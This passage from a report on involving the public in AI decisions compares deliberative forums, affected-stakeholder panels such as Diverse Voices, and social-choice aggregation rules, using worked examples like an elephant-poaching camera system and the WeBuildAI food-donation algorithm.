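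Stanford's forum was about AI agents, software that plans and acts on a user's behalf. Six companies took part, including Meta and Microsoft. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists two guiding questions, how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Both assume that people will use agents. Participants could still object within those limits, and they were cautious about agents handling complex medical or financial tasks.

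Organisers elsewhere have asked directly whether a project should go ahead. The South Korean poll whose records the simulation researchers used asked in 2017 whether to resume or halt construction of two partly built nuclear reactors. The same kind of question could also be asked about software. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) asked 43 people in Austria to decide whether to deploy an algorithm that scores jobseekers' chances of finding work. Their decision had no practical effect, because the employment agency had already put the real system on hold over privacy objections. The study still shows that people without technical training can consider whether to deploy a system in a session of one to two hours.

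### What deliberation changes

Supporters of deliberation expect participants to end up better informed and to have reasons for their views. Nenad Stojanović, a co-organiser of the Swiss assembly, describes the change in the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* as turning "intuitive opinion into reflective judgment". A further hope is that people who dislike a proposal will say what would make it acceptable. The clearest measurements come from another Stanford forum in November 2025, run with Meta, in which 319 Americans discussed glasses with built-in AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) asked them when such glasses should record:

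| Proposal | Support, before and after | Oppose, before and after | Don't know or no answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses decide by themselves | 18.2% → 16.0% | 54.7% → 72.7% | 13.3% → 3.9% |
| The glasses choose, but ask permission first | 41.3% → 46.0% | 29.4% → 32.9% | 14.9% → 4.4% |
| Only when the wearer tells them to | 72.5% → 85.5% | 8.5% → 3.4% | 10.0% → 1.9% |

Opposition to glasses that decide by themselves rose by 18 percentage points, while support fell by only about 2 points. Nearly all of the net change came from fewer people being undecided or in the middle. The discussion seems to have helped people form opinions more than it changed existing ones, although these totals can hide people who switched in opposite directions. The figures cover only participants, so they include any change that would have happened without the forum.

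People usually come out of these forums more positive about AI in general. In the forums that Stanford ran with Meta and other companies from 2023 to 2025, the share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose in all ten national samples, by between 1.1 and 11.8 points. The Swiss citizens also reported a more favourable view of AI afterwards. This could be because better information corrected exaggerated fears, or because participants spent several days with friendly experts at an event run by an organisation that makes AI. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these explanations. Liking AI more also does not mean accepting every use of it, as the glasses results show.

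Residents in the UK dialogue became more favourable to AI in some respects and more worried in others. Many had assumed that all AI works like ChatGPT, makes the same mistakes and uses as much energy. They were surprised to learn that a tool for processing planning maps was small, cheap to run and unlikely to make things up. *Building AI for public services like public infrastructure* (ai@cam, 2026) reports that details like these changed how residents judged the projects. Residents had also become more worried since the first phase about AI's use of water and energy, and about young people losing entry-level jobs. The two workshops were six months apart, and many residents had started using AI more at work and at home in that time, so the forum can explain only part of either change.

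The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants in the forum on AI agents became more open to high-risk uses if they had privacy safeguards and could approve an action before the agent carried it out. This finding is useful to a developer who intends to provide those safeguards, but it doesn't apply to a product without them. A company could easily misuse it by reporting that the public is open to AI agents in medicine without mentioning the approval step.

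### Who frames the question

The usual remedy for a slanted charge or briefing is to hire independent facilitators, but they can treat every juror fairly and still ask the wrong question. The Brussels researchers hired an outside firm, which did not prevent the most serious bias in their jury because the facilitators followed the instruction to avoid the question of whether to use AI.

Stanford also has outsiders check the briefing materials. For the forum on AI agents, academics and non-profit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, reviewed them for balance and accuracy. Reviewers should notice if a briefing lists five benefits and only one risk. They are less likely to object that a briefing on how people should use agents leaves out whether people want agents at all, unless the organisers also invite them to comment on the agenda.

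Another approach is to let participants decide what to discuss, as the Swiss organisers did. In the exit survey, 39 of the 40 citizens rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 on average and the facilitators' at 10.1. These are good scores, but they only measure whether people noticed a slant. One Brussels juror noticed that an option was missing, and others may have just answered the question they were given.

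Pop Stefanija and Heyman would go further and have the people most affected define the problem. In their own case, no public had formed around AI and brownouts, so the researchers had to invent the issue and gather people to discuss it. If residents had started from power cuts instead, they might have asked for batteries or better insulation and never mentioned software, which would also have been a finding, though an awkward one for a project about AI.

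### Experts and confident speakers

Jurors depend on witnesses for most of what they know about a system, and the organisers choose the witnesses. In Brussels, both witnesses were academics. The organisers did not invite members of local energy-sharing groups, partly for practical reasons and partly because of their assumptions about who counts as an expert. In Switzerland, the main speaker on the first two days was Marcel Salathé, co-director of the centre that organised the assembly. Among other things, the citizens proposed lasting public funding of AI research, and they named EPFL as one example. They might well have proposed this anyway, since 57% of people in the earlier survey already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, more than trusted any other type of organisation. Still, a more independent choice of speaker would have made the proposal more convincing.

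Stanford's remedy is to put experts who disagree on the same panel and have them answer questions the small groups have written, which gives participants some control over what they hear. Schmude and colleagues gave their participants more control by breaking the information about the jobseeker algorithm into 36 short questions and answers, on topics from its data to the reasons for using it, and letting them choose which to read. People who worked alone explored the explanations in more depth and did better on the study's tasks than people in groups. The groups were better at building a shared understanding and finding arguments for and against the system. With 12 individuals and 8 groups, these results are suggestive at most, but they are a good reason to give jurors time to read alone before they talk.

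Witnesses have less of an advantage over participants who know something the witnesses don't. The UK organisers added three people to the second workshop to include more participants from lower socio-economic groups, particularly people who had lived in social housing. Residents with that experience quickly pointed out that a better bidding tool would not create more homes. They did not need to understand machine learning to make that argument, and the developers could not answer it with a technical explanation.

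Confident participants can also dominate discussions. Stanford's platform addresses this with a speaking queue and prompts. The Swiss facilitators used a "power walk" exercise to make people aware that some of them would find it easier to speak than others. The Swiss participants rated respect in the discussions at 10.1 out of 11, but this score can't establish whether the exercise was responsible.

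### Pressure to agree

A jury that has to produce a joint text has a reason to play down its disagreements, so it can leave out a strong objection without answering it. Pop Stefanija and Heyman think that in Brussels the aim of consensus narrowed the discussion and led to a list of principles that few people would oppose.

Opinions sometimes move closer together. In the 2023 forum on chatbots, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that people who used chatbots and people who did not generally moved towards each other after discussion. Each side may have learned from the other, or people may have disliked being the odd one out. Ranking participants from most to least favourable before and after discussion can help distinguish these explanations. If everyone only drifts towards the middle, the order stays the same, but if an argument persuades some people and leaves others unmoved,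 the order changes. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) examined this kind of reordering and linked opinion change to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments, which is more encouraging than conformity.

Organisers can also have people think through their own views before they hear anyone else's. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants reflected with an AI system before joining a group. Their opinions moved by an average of 0.73 points on a seven-point scale over the experiment, compared with 0.76 and 0.79 in the two other conditions. The direction of the change did not differ either. Reflecting with AI therefore did not seem to push people towards a particular answer, though this does not show that it protects them from group pressure.

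Deliberative polls avoid much of the problem by not asking for agreement. Each person fills in the final questionnaire separately, so participants can stay silent in the discussion and still record their opposition. The Americans discussing AI glasses considered whether the glasses should choose what to record and ask permission first. Support rose to 46% and opposition to 33%, while the average score hardly moved. A jury with the same views would have had to outvote a third of its members or find wording vague enough for all of them to sign.

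## Panels of people the system would affect

A jury of 25 with three seats reserved for elephant hunters still spends most of its time listening to people who don't hunt. On a panel of affected people, everyone either hunts or knows hunters well, and farmers have a separate panel. The team can't use these panels to estimate what the whole district thinks, but it gets a detailed account of how the cameras would affect the people they record.

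Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, argues for starting with the people a system would affect instead of a random sample. Young, who helped develop the Diverse Voices method, doesn't claim that affected people represent everyone, but she expects the changes they ask for to protect everyone else too. This is sometimes true, as when captions made for deaf viewers also help people watching in a noisy room. It can't be true where interests conflict. For example, a rule that stops rangers from identifying hunters does nothing for villagers who want the elephants alive.

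### Why lived experience counts as expertise

Diverse Voices treats panel members as "experiential experts", alongside technical and policy experts. The idea has roots in feminist philosophy. *The Equitable AI Research Roundtable (EARR)* (Smith-Loud, Smart and colleagues, 2023) draws on Patricia Hill Collins and Sandra Harding, who argue that people in marginalised groups have to learn the dominant group's assumptions to get by, while their own lives often contradict those assumptions. They are therefore well placed to notice mistakes that others miss. This is a reason to seek their help in finding problems, but they can still be wrong.

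Affected people can also criticise technical choices. For *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people in a US county where an algorithm had ranked homeless people for housing for over two years. Twelve of the interviewees were or had been homeless. The algorithm scored applicants by predicting whether, over the next year, they would visit emergency rooms frequently, stay in a mental hospital or be booked into jail. A formerly homeless participant objected that this favoured people who cause problems for others over people who suffer quietly. A service provider added that it seemed to measure costs to institutions more than harm to people. Both were criticising what the model predicts, which developers usually decide among themselves. Some county staff had doubted that anyone without AI training could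 give useful feedback on the algorithm.

In the policing study, *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, community members questioned how officers on the street collect data about low-income and minority communities. A developer with only the finished dataset would have trouble seeing that problem.

### The Diverse Voices method

The University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab developed Diverse Voices in 2015 to improve policy documents about technology before publication. It borrows from a cheap way of testing software, in which a few independent experts quickly find many of the faults but not all of them. The procedure has six steps:

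1. Two facilitators choose a polished draft whose authors are willing to change it. They may make it look rougher, because people criticise unfinished work more freely.
2. They list direct and indirect stakeholders and choose at least three groups.
3. They recruit a separate panel of at least three people for each group. At least one must live the experience in question, and the others may be relatives or people who work for organisations serving the group. Everyone gets the draft at least two weeks ahead.
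4. Each panel meets for 90 minutes. After introductions, the facilitators show short videos or cartoons of the technology in everyday use and ask for first impressions. The panel then spends about an hour on the draft, looking for what is wrong or missing.
5. The facilitators code the transcript by theme. They mark each comment on the draft, put similar comments under one label, and group the labels into broader themes. They do this within each panel, never across panels.
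6. They send the authors a memo that gives each point a title, a summary, supporting quotations and page numbers. Panel members see the revised document before publication and can say if it still fails to address their concerns.

One panel takes each facilitator about 40 hours, mostly for recruiting and writing up, so the minimum of three panels takes about 240 hours of staff time. Each panel member spends about six hours, including reading.

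Facilitators choose the groups by weighing how badly the technology could harm each one and how hard it is for that group to be heard elsewhere. For a paper on automated vehicles, they passed over older people and fleet drivers because advocacy groups already spoke for them. In the elephant case, the hunters would come first, since the cameras could lead to their arrest and they can hardly defend illegal hunting at a public meeting. Farmers who lose crops might come second. A conservation charity might rank lower because, although it cares a great deal about the outcome, it can easily get a meeting with the minister. The method requires facilitators to be open about their reasons but doesn't prescribe an ethical theory for weighing these factors, so two careful teams could choose different groups.

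### Augmented reality and automated vehicles

The developers first tried the method on a white paper about augmented reality, which overlays digital information on the physical world, and then on a strategy paper about how governments can promote automated driving.

| Panel | Who took part | What they pointed out |
|---|---|---|
| *Augmented reality:* people with disabilities | A blind developer of assistive technology, a researcher raised by deaf parents, someone working on accessibility | The definition covered adding to the senses but not replacing one |
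| Current and former prisoners | A former prisoner who advocates for imprisoned fathers, a prison teacher whose parent had been in prison, a lawyer | Police could run background checks on anyone in view; prisons could use the technology for teaching |
| Women | A scientist, the director of a group for girls in technology, a startup employee | It could make women feel safer in public and help them document abuse |
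| *Automated vehicles:* young people | A 16-year-old active in state politics, an educator, a parent working for an education foundation | Data from the cars could expose teenagers to parents and police; liability was unclear if every passenger was a minor |
| People who don't drive | A cyclist, a recent immigrant who used buses and a bicycle, a transit advocate who had sold her car | The paper took for granted that governments should promote the cars |
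| People on extremely low incomes | Two people with experience of poverty, leaders of two organisations serving poor or homeless people | Higher fuel taxes and stricter enforcement would punish people who can't afford newer cars |

The definition had legal consequences. If augmented reality only adds to what people can already see, a government could reasonably ban it in public toilets to protect privacy. But a blind person might use it to find the way, and a definition that includes replacing a sense supports treating the device as assistive technology. Ryan Calo, the white paper's lead author, changed the definition. He and his co-authors also added that the technology might make women feel more secure, where the draft had mentioned only the threat to their privacy. The women also corrected the facilitators, who had shared the draft's assumption.

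The panels still missed an important problem related to race. After the paper came out, *Pokémon Go* sent players into unfamiliar places, sometimes at night, holding up their phones, and many young men of colour did not feel safe playing it. Calo suggested that facilitators consider always running a panel on race.

The automated-driving paper changed little, if at all. Its author, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, agreed that some of his proposals could hurt some very poor people in the near term. He kept them because he thinks driving is too cheap for the costs it imposes on others. A mother of two small children had told the panel that she would drive unregistered and uninsured under such rules. The panel of non-drivers had also raised the most basic question about the policy, whether automated vehicles are good at all. Smith said this was outside the paper's scope, and the method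 did not require him to answer it. The panel members heard nothing more because he made no revisions to show them.

The method had more effect when the authors had asked for it. A Washington State committee wanted help revising the principles that govern technology in the state's courts, so the facilitators ran four panels. UW Tech Policy Lab's *Article highlights success of 'Diverse Voices' impacting court system* (2024) lists two new principles, on human touch and language access, among the results. According to Legal Ruralism's *Rural Legal Scholarship* (2024), the state Supreme Court adopted the revised principles. One rural panellist described a judge who stopped an assistant from doing legal research on a phone but did not object to a laptop. The panel proposed training people who work in the justice system, because a technology is useless if nobody there knows when they may use it.

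### Using a panel before there is anything to correct

Diverse Voices panels deliberately meet late, once there is a draft, so that organisers can check whether the panel's comments changed the text. A team making an early decision about an AI system has no text for a panel to correct. Partnership on AI's *Methods for Inclusion*, which draws on the non-profit's 2019 trial of Diverse Voices, concludes that the method doesn't suit every stage of a project and can't guarantee that developers use what they hear. A team using it early therefore needs to replace the draft with a short proposal, ask about the problem before the solution, and address the memo to someone with the authority to cancel the project.

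*From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a team needs to build before consulting a panel. The researchers surveyed 30 residents of Los Angeles County about a phone app that would estimate a home's wildfire risk from photographs, and seven of them also joined an online town hall. The app existed only as sketches of eight screens, with an invented risk score of 72 out of 100. Two-thirds said they would be likely to use it. But 65.5% named cost as the main barrier to acting on its advice, and a risk score would not help them pay for repairs. The researchers used the answers to write design requirements. A team still deciding whether to build the app could have asked whether residents would rather have a grant for repairs.

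Kuo and colleagues used comic strips, which also work for people who read little, to gather views on a system a county was already using to rank people for housing. Each of the eight strips covered one design decision, starting with the problem the system was meant to solve. A strip set the scene, left a blank panel for the participant's own idea, and only then revealed what the designers had chosen. Some participants rejected the whole idea of ranking people and wanted the county to provide more homes or prevent homelessness. The researchers note that the last panel can equally show a proposed design, so the method can also be used before deployment. The strips followed a fictional character so that people could discuss homelessness without talking about themselves, and hunters might need the same protection.

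A one-page proposal for the elephant case might read as follows:

> Should this district use cameras to detect elephant hunting? We have not decided, and we have not bought or built anything. People here hunt elephants, which is against the law. Elephants also eat farmers' maize. We would like to know whether you see either as a problem. One idea is to put cameras on forest paths. Software would pick out pictures of people and send them to rangers, who could stop anyone they suspected of hunting. The cameras would also photograph people gathering firewood, and the software would make mistakes. The district could instead hire more rangers, build fences around the maize, pay for lost crops, or change nothing. You may have a better idea. If the district did use cameras, it would still have to decide where to put them, who could see the pictures, and how long to store them. We will publish what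 we heard, without names, and reply to it within a month. The attached page lists the findings that would make us drop the cameras, and who decides whether we have reached them. You can leave at any time and keep your payment. We will not ask whether you have hunted.

The facilitator would ask the first two questions below before handing out the page:

1. What, if anything, would you change about how people and elephants live together here?
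2. What have people already tried, and what happened?
3. What have we got wrong on this page, or left out?
4. Who would be better off with the cameras, and who would be worse off?
5. Which of the options would you choose, including leaving things as they are?
6. Should the district use cameras, or any other technology, for this at all?
7. If you said no, could any change to the plan alter your answer? If you said yes, what would make you want the cameras taken down?
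8. Who else should we ask?

Members should answer the sixth question on paper before they discuss it, so that nobody has to refuse in front of the others. Facilitators should report those answers separately, so that a refusal isn't classified as one more concern during thematic coding.

The panel can also comment on technical choices at this stage. The *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* asks teams whether they will involve stakeholders in both formulating the problem and choosing what the system predicts. Most toolkits for responsible AI start too late for this because, as Kawakami and colleagues point out, they assume that someone has already decided to build the system. CDT's *To AI or Not to AI* (2025) is an exception, a guide that helps public agencies decide whether to proceed.

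### One-off panels and standing councils

Unlike a Diverse Voices panel, which meets once, a standing council keeps its members for years and sees one project after another. The roundtable that Smith-Loud and colleagues describe has advised teams inside a large technology company since 2019. The company pays the members, and product teams show them early work, including known failures.

In one case, teams wanted the council to approve ways of estimating users' demographics to test whether products worked equally well for different groups. Members replied that the deeper problem was whether people could trust a big technology company with such data. A one-off panel could have raised the same objection, but it would not have been there to repeat it when another team proposed a similar plan.

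The council has no veto and no formal place in the company's governance of AI. Its first members were mostly professors, researchers and directors at non-profit organisations, who know a lot about affected communities but may not live as most people in them do. Amsterdam's Participation Council includes people who receive welfare benefits, so it is closer to a panel of affected people. Long membership can also make a council less critical. Smith-Loud and colleagues report that members come to trust the company more and could pass that trust on to their communities. They consider this a benefit, but their group includes the council's organisers and several of its members, and a company could value the same effect as publicity.

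A council therefore suits an organisation that expects to propose many systems and needs someone to remember its earlier promises. For a single decision about whether to build, a new panel is probably better, because its members have no long relationship with the developer to protect. If they approve the system with conditions, the developer can call them back to check that those conditions have been met.

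### Objections to small panels

If a fifth of hunters share a particular worry, a panel of three hunters picked at random has a 51% chance of including none of them. With three such panels, the chance falls to 13%. UW Tech Policy Lab's *Diverse Voices* (2017) accepts this limitation, promising progress rather than perfection and making no claim to be fully representative. The limitation is acceptable when the panel's job is to find faults, because a bad definition is bad even if only one person notices it. A verdict needs more people, since two members of a panel of three should not be able to decide for 300 hunters. A team whose stop condition depends on the hunters' answer should therefore run several panels and then ask the remaining hunters.

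Panel members may also be speaking for people who never chose them. Diverse Voices allows two of three members to be relatives or advocates, and the rural panel on court technology consisted of two attorneys and a legal assistant. Partnership on AI wanted to reach communities that developers seldom consult, yet the invitation in its *Appendix B* is for a panel of people who buy IT systems for their organisations. Advocates can still contribute because they have seen many cases and can often speak with less risk. But Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* warns that people in the same community are as likely to disagree as to agree. A team can require that most members live the experience themselves and note beside each comment whether the speaker does.

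Recruiting rural residents for the court panels took 30 hours, compared with 10 for legal professionals, and the facilitators found the rural panellists through librarians. Kuo and colleagues reached homeless people through county workers and charities, a method that is likely to miss anyone who avoids both.

Serving on a panel is also work, and panellists may have little time or money to spare. The augmented-reality panellists received nothing. Those on the vehicle panels received $150, or about $25 an hour if they spent the usual six hours. Partnership on AI offered $200 for four to six hours, and Kuo and colleagues paid $60 for sessions that averaged 108 minutes, about $33 an hour. Payment addresses the complaint about unpaid labour, but paid panellists may still feel that their effort was wasted, as members of the vehicle panels had some reason to.

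Finally, separate panels don't have to respond to one another's concerns. The women on the augmented-reality panel liked the idea of discreetly recording abuse, while the panel on imprisonment feared that police would use the same devices to watch poor and minority neighbourhoods. A strict limit on recording in public might reassure the second panel but make it harder for women to record abuse. The facilitators analysed each panel separately, so it was up to the authors to settle any such conflict.

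A hunter will say little with a ranger in the room, so it helps to keep the groups apart. Kuo and colleagues did this but still let the groups respond to each other. They interviewed people one at a time, and after each comic strip they showed the participant a few anonymous answers from earlier interviews, including some from other groups. Homeless people could disagree with county workers without facing them. The elephant team could do the same by taking the farmers' unsigned comments to the hunters and bringing back the replies.

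## Computing a group choice from individual preferences

Panels can tell the elephant team how cameras would affect hunters and farmers, but the team still has to combine the answers of thousands of people who disagree. Computational social choice does this in up to four steps:

1. The team defines the options and their attributes, such as how long a camera system would store its footage.
2. It asks people to rank the options, or to choose between two at a time.
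3. If there are too many options to ask about, it fits a model of each person to predict how they would rank the rest.
4. An aggregation rule turns the individual rankings into one group result.

Mistakes in the first step carry through to the later ones. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) points out that many policy questions are too nuanced for a short list of options fixed in advance. Polis, an online platform, partly avoids this problem because participants write the statements that others vote on. The attributes matter as much as the options. If none of them concerns who polices the hunt, collecting more data won't reveal that the old hunter objects to outsiders doing it.

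### Modelling one person's preferences

The simplest model is a weighted sum. It multiplies the value of each attribute by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a farmer cares about how much of her maize a system would save and how long it would keep pictures of her:

> score = 0.1 × crop loss prevented (in percentage points) − 0.5 × weeks of storage

Design A prevents 30 points of crop loss and stores footage for four weeks, so it scores 3 − 2 = 1. Design B prevents 10 points and stores footage for one week, so it scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that she chooses the first design. A difference of 0.5 gives odds of about 1.65 to 1, so she would choose A about 62% of the time.

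The team has to infer her weights from her answers. If she chooses A, then 20 extra points of crop protection matter more to her than three extra weeks of storage, so a week of storage matters less to her than 6.7 points. If she then rejects a design that would save four more points of maize but store footage for one more week, a week must matter more to her than 4 points. Each further answer can narrow the range, and the most useful questions are those she finds hardest to decide. Because people also contradict themselves, the team uses software to find the weights that make her whole set of answers most probable. More consistent answers produce larger weights and predicted probabilities closer to 0 or 100%.

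A weighted sum assumes that enough of one good can make up for any loss of another. If a hunter refuses cameras at any price, the model would give cameras a very large negative weight but still predict that he would accept them for enough money.

### Four aggregation rules and three winners

With only three options, people can rank them directly and the team needs no model. Suppose 100 residents rank a full camera system, a limited one that covers only the edges of the maize fields, and no system:

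| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Full | Limited | None |
| 35 | None | Limited | Full |
| 20 | Limited | None | Full |

The result depends on the aggregation rule:

| Rule | How it works | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The option with the most first places wins | Full 45, none 35, limited 20 | Full |
| Runoff | The option with the fewest first places drops out, and its voters' next choices count | None 55, full 45 | None |
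| Borda count | A first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0 | Limited 120, full 90, none 90 | Limited |
| Pairwise majority | An option wins if it beats each of the others head to head | Limited beats full 55–45 and none 65–35 | Limited |

Plurality picks the full system even though 55 of the 100 residents rank it last. The runoff eliminates the limited system, which would have beaten either of the others head to head. The limited system has a good case on these ballots, although only 20 residents rank it first. A developer who sees the ballots before choosing the rule can get any of the three results and still describe the process as a vote. The team should therefore announce the rule in advance, along with any stop conditions.

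### What a ranking leaves out

The 35 people who rank "no system" first all rank the limited system second. Some may be willing to accept it, while others may consider it intolerable but less bad than the full system. Their ballots are the same in either case, so the limited system still gets 120 Borda points.

The team could find out by letting people mark any option as unacceptable. Suppose the 55 people who rank the full system last all mark it, 30 people mark the limited system, and 10 farmers mark having no system because they couldn't get by if they lost more maize. The limited system still wins under Borda count, but the team now knows that 30 residents reject it. The team can also check whether those 30 include most of the hunters, which could trigger a stop condition that the rankings alone would not. The farmers' marks matter too, because they show that having no system would also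 harm people.

A voter can use these marks to gain influence by marking every option except her first choice. The marks also don't record reasons, so the team would need to ask people what change, if any, would lead them to remove a mark.

When people rank values instead of options, they may mean different things by the same value. Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, give the example of two people who both put security first, one of whom wants widespread gun ownership and the other strict gun control. A group ranking with security at the top would hide their disagreement, and averaging their definitions could produce one that neither accepts. One remedy they suggest is to split the value into "public security" and "private security" before anyone ranks it. In the elephant case, "protecting our way of life" might need splitting too, since a farmer and a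 hunter could both put it first.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, published in 1951, is about rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two. The rule must work for every possible combination of individual rankings. The group ranking must cover all the options and be transitive, meaning that if the group ranks *a* at least as high as *b*, and *b* at least as high as *c*, it ranks *a* at least as high as *c*. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

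- If everyone ranks one option above another, the group does too.
- The group's ordering of any two options depends only on how each person orders those two. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, a voter whose every strict preference the group ranking follows whatever the others want.

The theorem reveals limits with as few as two voters, provided there are at least three options. Bondi and colleagues mistakenly give the minimum as three voters.

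Borda count fails the independence condition, so whoever writes the list of options has some power over the result. Suppose the developer adds a slightly worse copy of the full system to the 100-person ballot, and everyone ranks it just below the original. A first place now earns 3 points, and the full system gets 190 points, the limited one 175, no system 145 and the copy 90. The full system wins, although nobody has changed how they rank the original three options.

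Pairwise majority satisfies independence, so it would still pick the limited system. But it doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose one resident ranks full over limited over none, a second ranks limited over none over full, and a third ranks none over full over limited. Two of the three prefer full to limited, two prefer limited to none, and two prefer none to full, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

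The majority preferences of the 100 residents form a clear order of limited, none, full, so the residents have a sensible group choice despite Arrow's theorem. Duncan Black showed that majority preferences can't go in a circle if the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. The residents meet this condition because the options run from no system to a limited one to the full one, and none of the 100 ranks the limited one last. A team can't count on the condition holding when the options differ in several ways at once, as cameras, fences and payments do.

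The theorem also doesn't establish which condition the team should give up. Some theorists think that independence is too strict. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024) studies weaker versions. Borda count satisfies one of these, in which the result may also depend on how many options a voter places between two others. Another response is to collect more than rankings. As Abia and colleagues note, Sen extended Arrow's framework to include how strongly people feel and comparisons between people. An "unacceptable" mark supplies a little of this information if people mean roughly the same thing by it.

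### When the majority wants the factory

None of these rules helps the minority in Bondi and colleagues' factory example. Suppose 900 people vote to build the polluting factory, and the 100 who live at the site vote against it. Because there are only two options, plurality, a runoff, Borda count and pairwise majority all give the same result, and the factory is built. Giving each of the 100 ten votes would block the factory, but it would also let them win every other vote in the town.

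The 100 therefore need a limit on what the vote can decide, to protect their basic entitlements whatever the majority gains. Residents could still vote on where to put the factory or which filters to fit, but not to make the air at their neighbours' homes unsafe. Without this limit, counting votes gives the same weight to a resident who dislikes the view as to one who can't breathe, even though the second has a stronger claim.

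A voting rule can do more for minorities when a group chooses several things at once. Suppose the same 1,000 residents can fund ten projects, and each approves as many as they like. The majority of 900 approve the same ten road and job schemes, and the other 100 approve a clinic. If the ten projects with the most approvals win, the 100 still get nothing they asked for.

A formal guarantee called justified representation rules this out. With *n* voters and *k* places to fill, it requires that whenever at least *n*/*k* voters all approve the same option, at least one of them approves something that wins. Here *n*/*k* is 100, so the ten winners must include the clinic or something else that at least one of the 100 approves. This is a weak requirement, because satisfying one member of the group is enough. Stronger versions entitle larger groups that agree on more options to more of the winning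 places.

Justified representation can help a team choose ten conditions for a camera system from a long list, but the hunters, at 3% of adults, would be too few to qualify unless the team chose at least 34 conditions. For a single decision on whether to build, *k* is 1, and only a group containing every voter qualifies. The method could therefore give the people beside the factory their clinic without preventing the factory from being built.

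Abia and colleagues describe a family of aggregation rules designed to account for minority views. Each rule gives the result that minimises the sum of the distances from everyone's views, with each distance raised to a power *p*. Suppose 90 people rate the importance of privacy at 0 out of 10, and 10 people rate it at 10. If *p* is 1, the group's rating is 0, the same as the majority's. If *p* is 2, the group's rating is 1, the average. As *p* approaches infinity, the rating approaches 5, halfway between the extremes.

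That last setting, which Abia and colleagues associate with the philosopher John Rawls, minimizes the largest distance. But it would also give 5 if only one person in the hundred had answered 10, so one person with an extreme answer can have as much influence as a tenth of the population. Abia and colleagues acknowledge that finding a suitable *p* between these extremes is hard. The choice of *p* determines how much a minority counts, but a developer could easily treat it as a technical setting.

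### Virtual voters for food donations

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, sends volunteers to take surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. On a busy day, each dispatcher had to find recipients for more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever recipients were convenient, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The non-profit wanted an algorithm that would spread the food more evenly without making volunteers drive much further.

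Stakeholders can't vote on every donation, so researchers built a model of each stakeholder to vote in their place. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) call this approach virtual democracy in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) describe in *WeBuildAI* how they built the models over a year with 23 participants: three staff, eight from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six from donors. The researchers chose the factors that people had mentioned most in earlier interviews and for which reliable data existed, including travel time, the poverty rate in the area and the date of the last donation.

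Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented recipients should get a donation, and software fitted a weighted-sum model to the answers. Those who continued wrote their own scoring rules. Thirteen then answered another 50 to 100 questions to update the fitted model. Of the fifteen people who finished the process, ten chose the fitted model to represent them and five chose their own rules.

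For each donation, all 23 models rank the possible recipients, and Borda count combines the rankings into a list of recommendations. A human dispatcher makes the final choice. Participants said how much each group should count, and on average they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. As a result, one employee's model counted about five times as much as one recipient organisation's. Participants largely wanted this gap, since they thought staff understood the whole operation best.

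Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with what dispatchers had actually done:

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index: 0 is equal, 100 means one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
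| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random would have been even more equal, with a Gini index of 32, but it would not have favoured poorer areas. These results come from a simulation that included only some of the constraints dispatchers faced, so they don't show how the algorithm would perform in daily use.

The people who eat the food had no models of their preferences. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally knew nothing about how the food reached them and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. In the terms used for the elephant case, the clients are indirect stakeholders who are greatly affected, and the method left them out, as a casual consultation might have. The participants also decided how the algorithm should weigh its factors, but not whether the non-profit should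 have one.

Virtual voters add another source of error, because a model may misjudge what the person it represents wants. Kahng and colleagues reported an accuracy of about 90% on pairwise choices. Lee and colleagues tested the fitted models of 14 participants on 50 new questions, and the average accuracy was 83%. One volunteer's model scored 56%, barely better than guessing.

Kahng and colleagues therefore asked which aggregation rules give the same result with predicted rankings as with true ones. They proved that Borda count is robust in this sense. If two options have sufficiently different average scores, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. Rules that follow pairwise majorities are not robust in this way. Suppose 100 people rank 40 pantries, with 55 putting A first and B second, and the other 45 putting B first and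 A last. A majority prefers A. The models can easily swap A and B for the 55, who rank them next to each other, but will seldom do so for the 45, who rank them far apart. If the models swap them for 11 of the 55, B wins by 56 to 44.

Borda count avoids this reversal by ranking B above A from the start, since A gets no points from the 45. Its result is stable, but someone who thinks the majority's favourite should win would call it wrong both times. The proof also assumes that each voter's model makes random errors, independently of the other models. If all the models lack an attribute that people care about, they may err in the same direction, and adding voters won't help.

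### Whether people give the same answer twice

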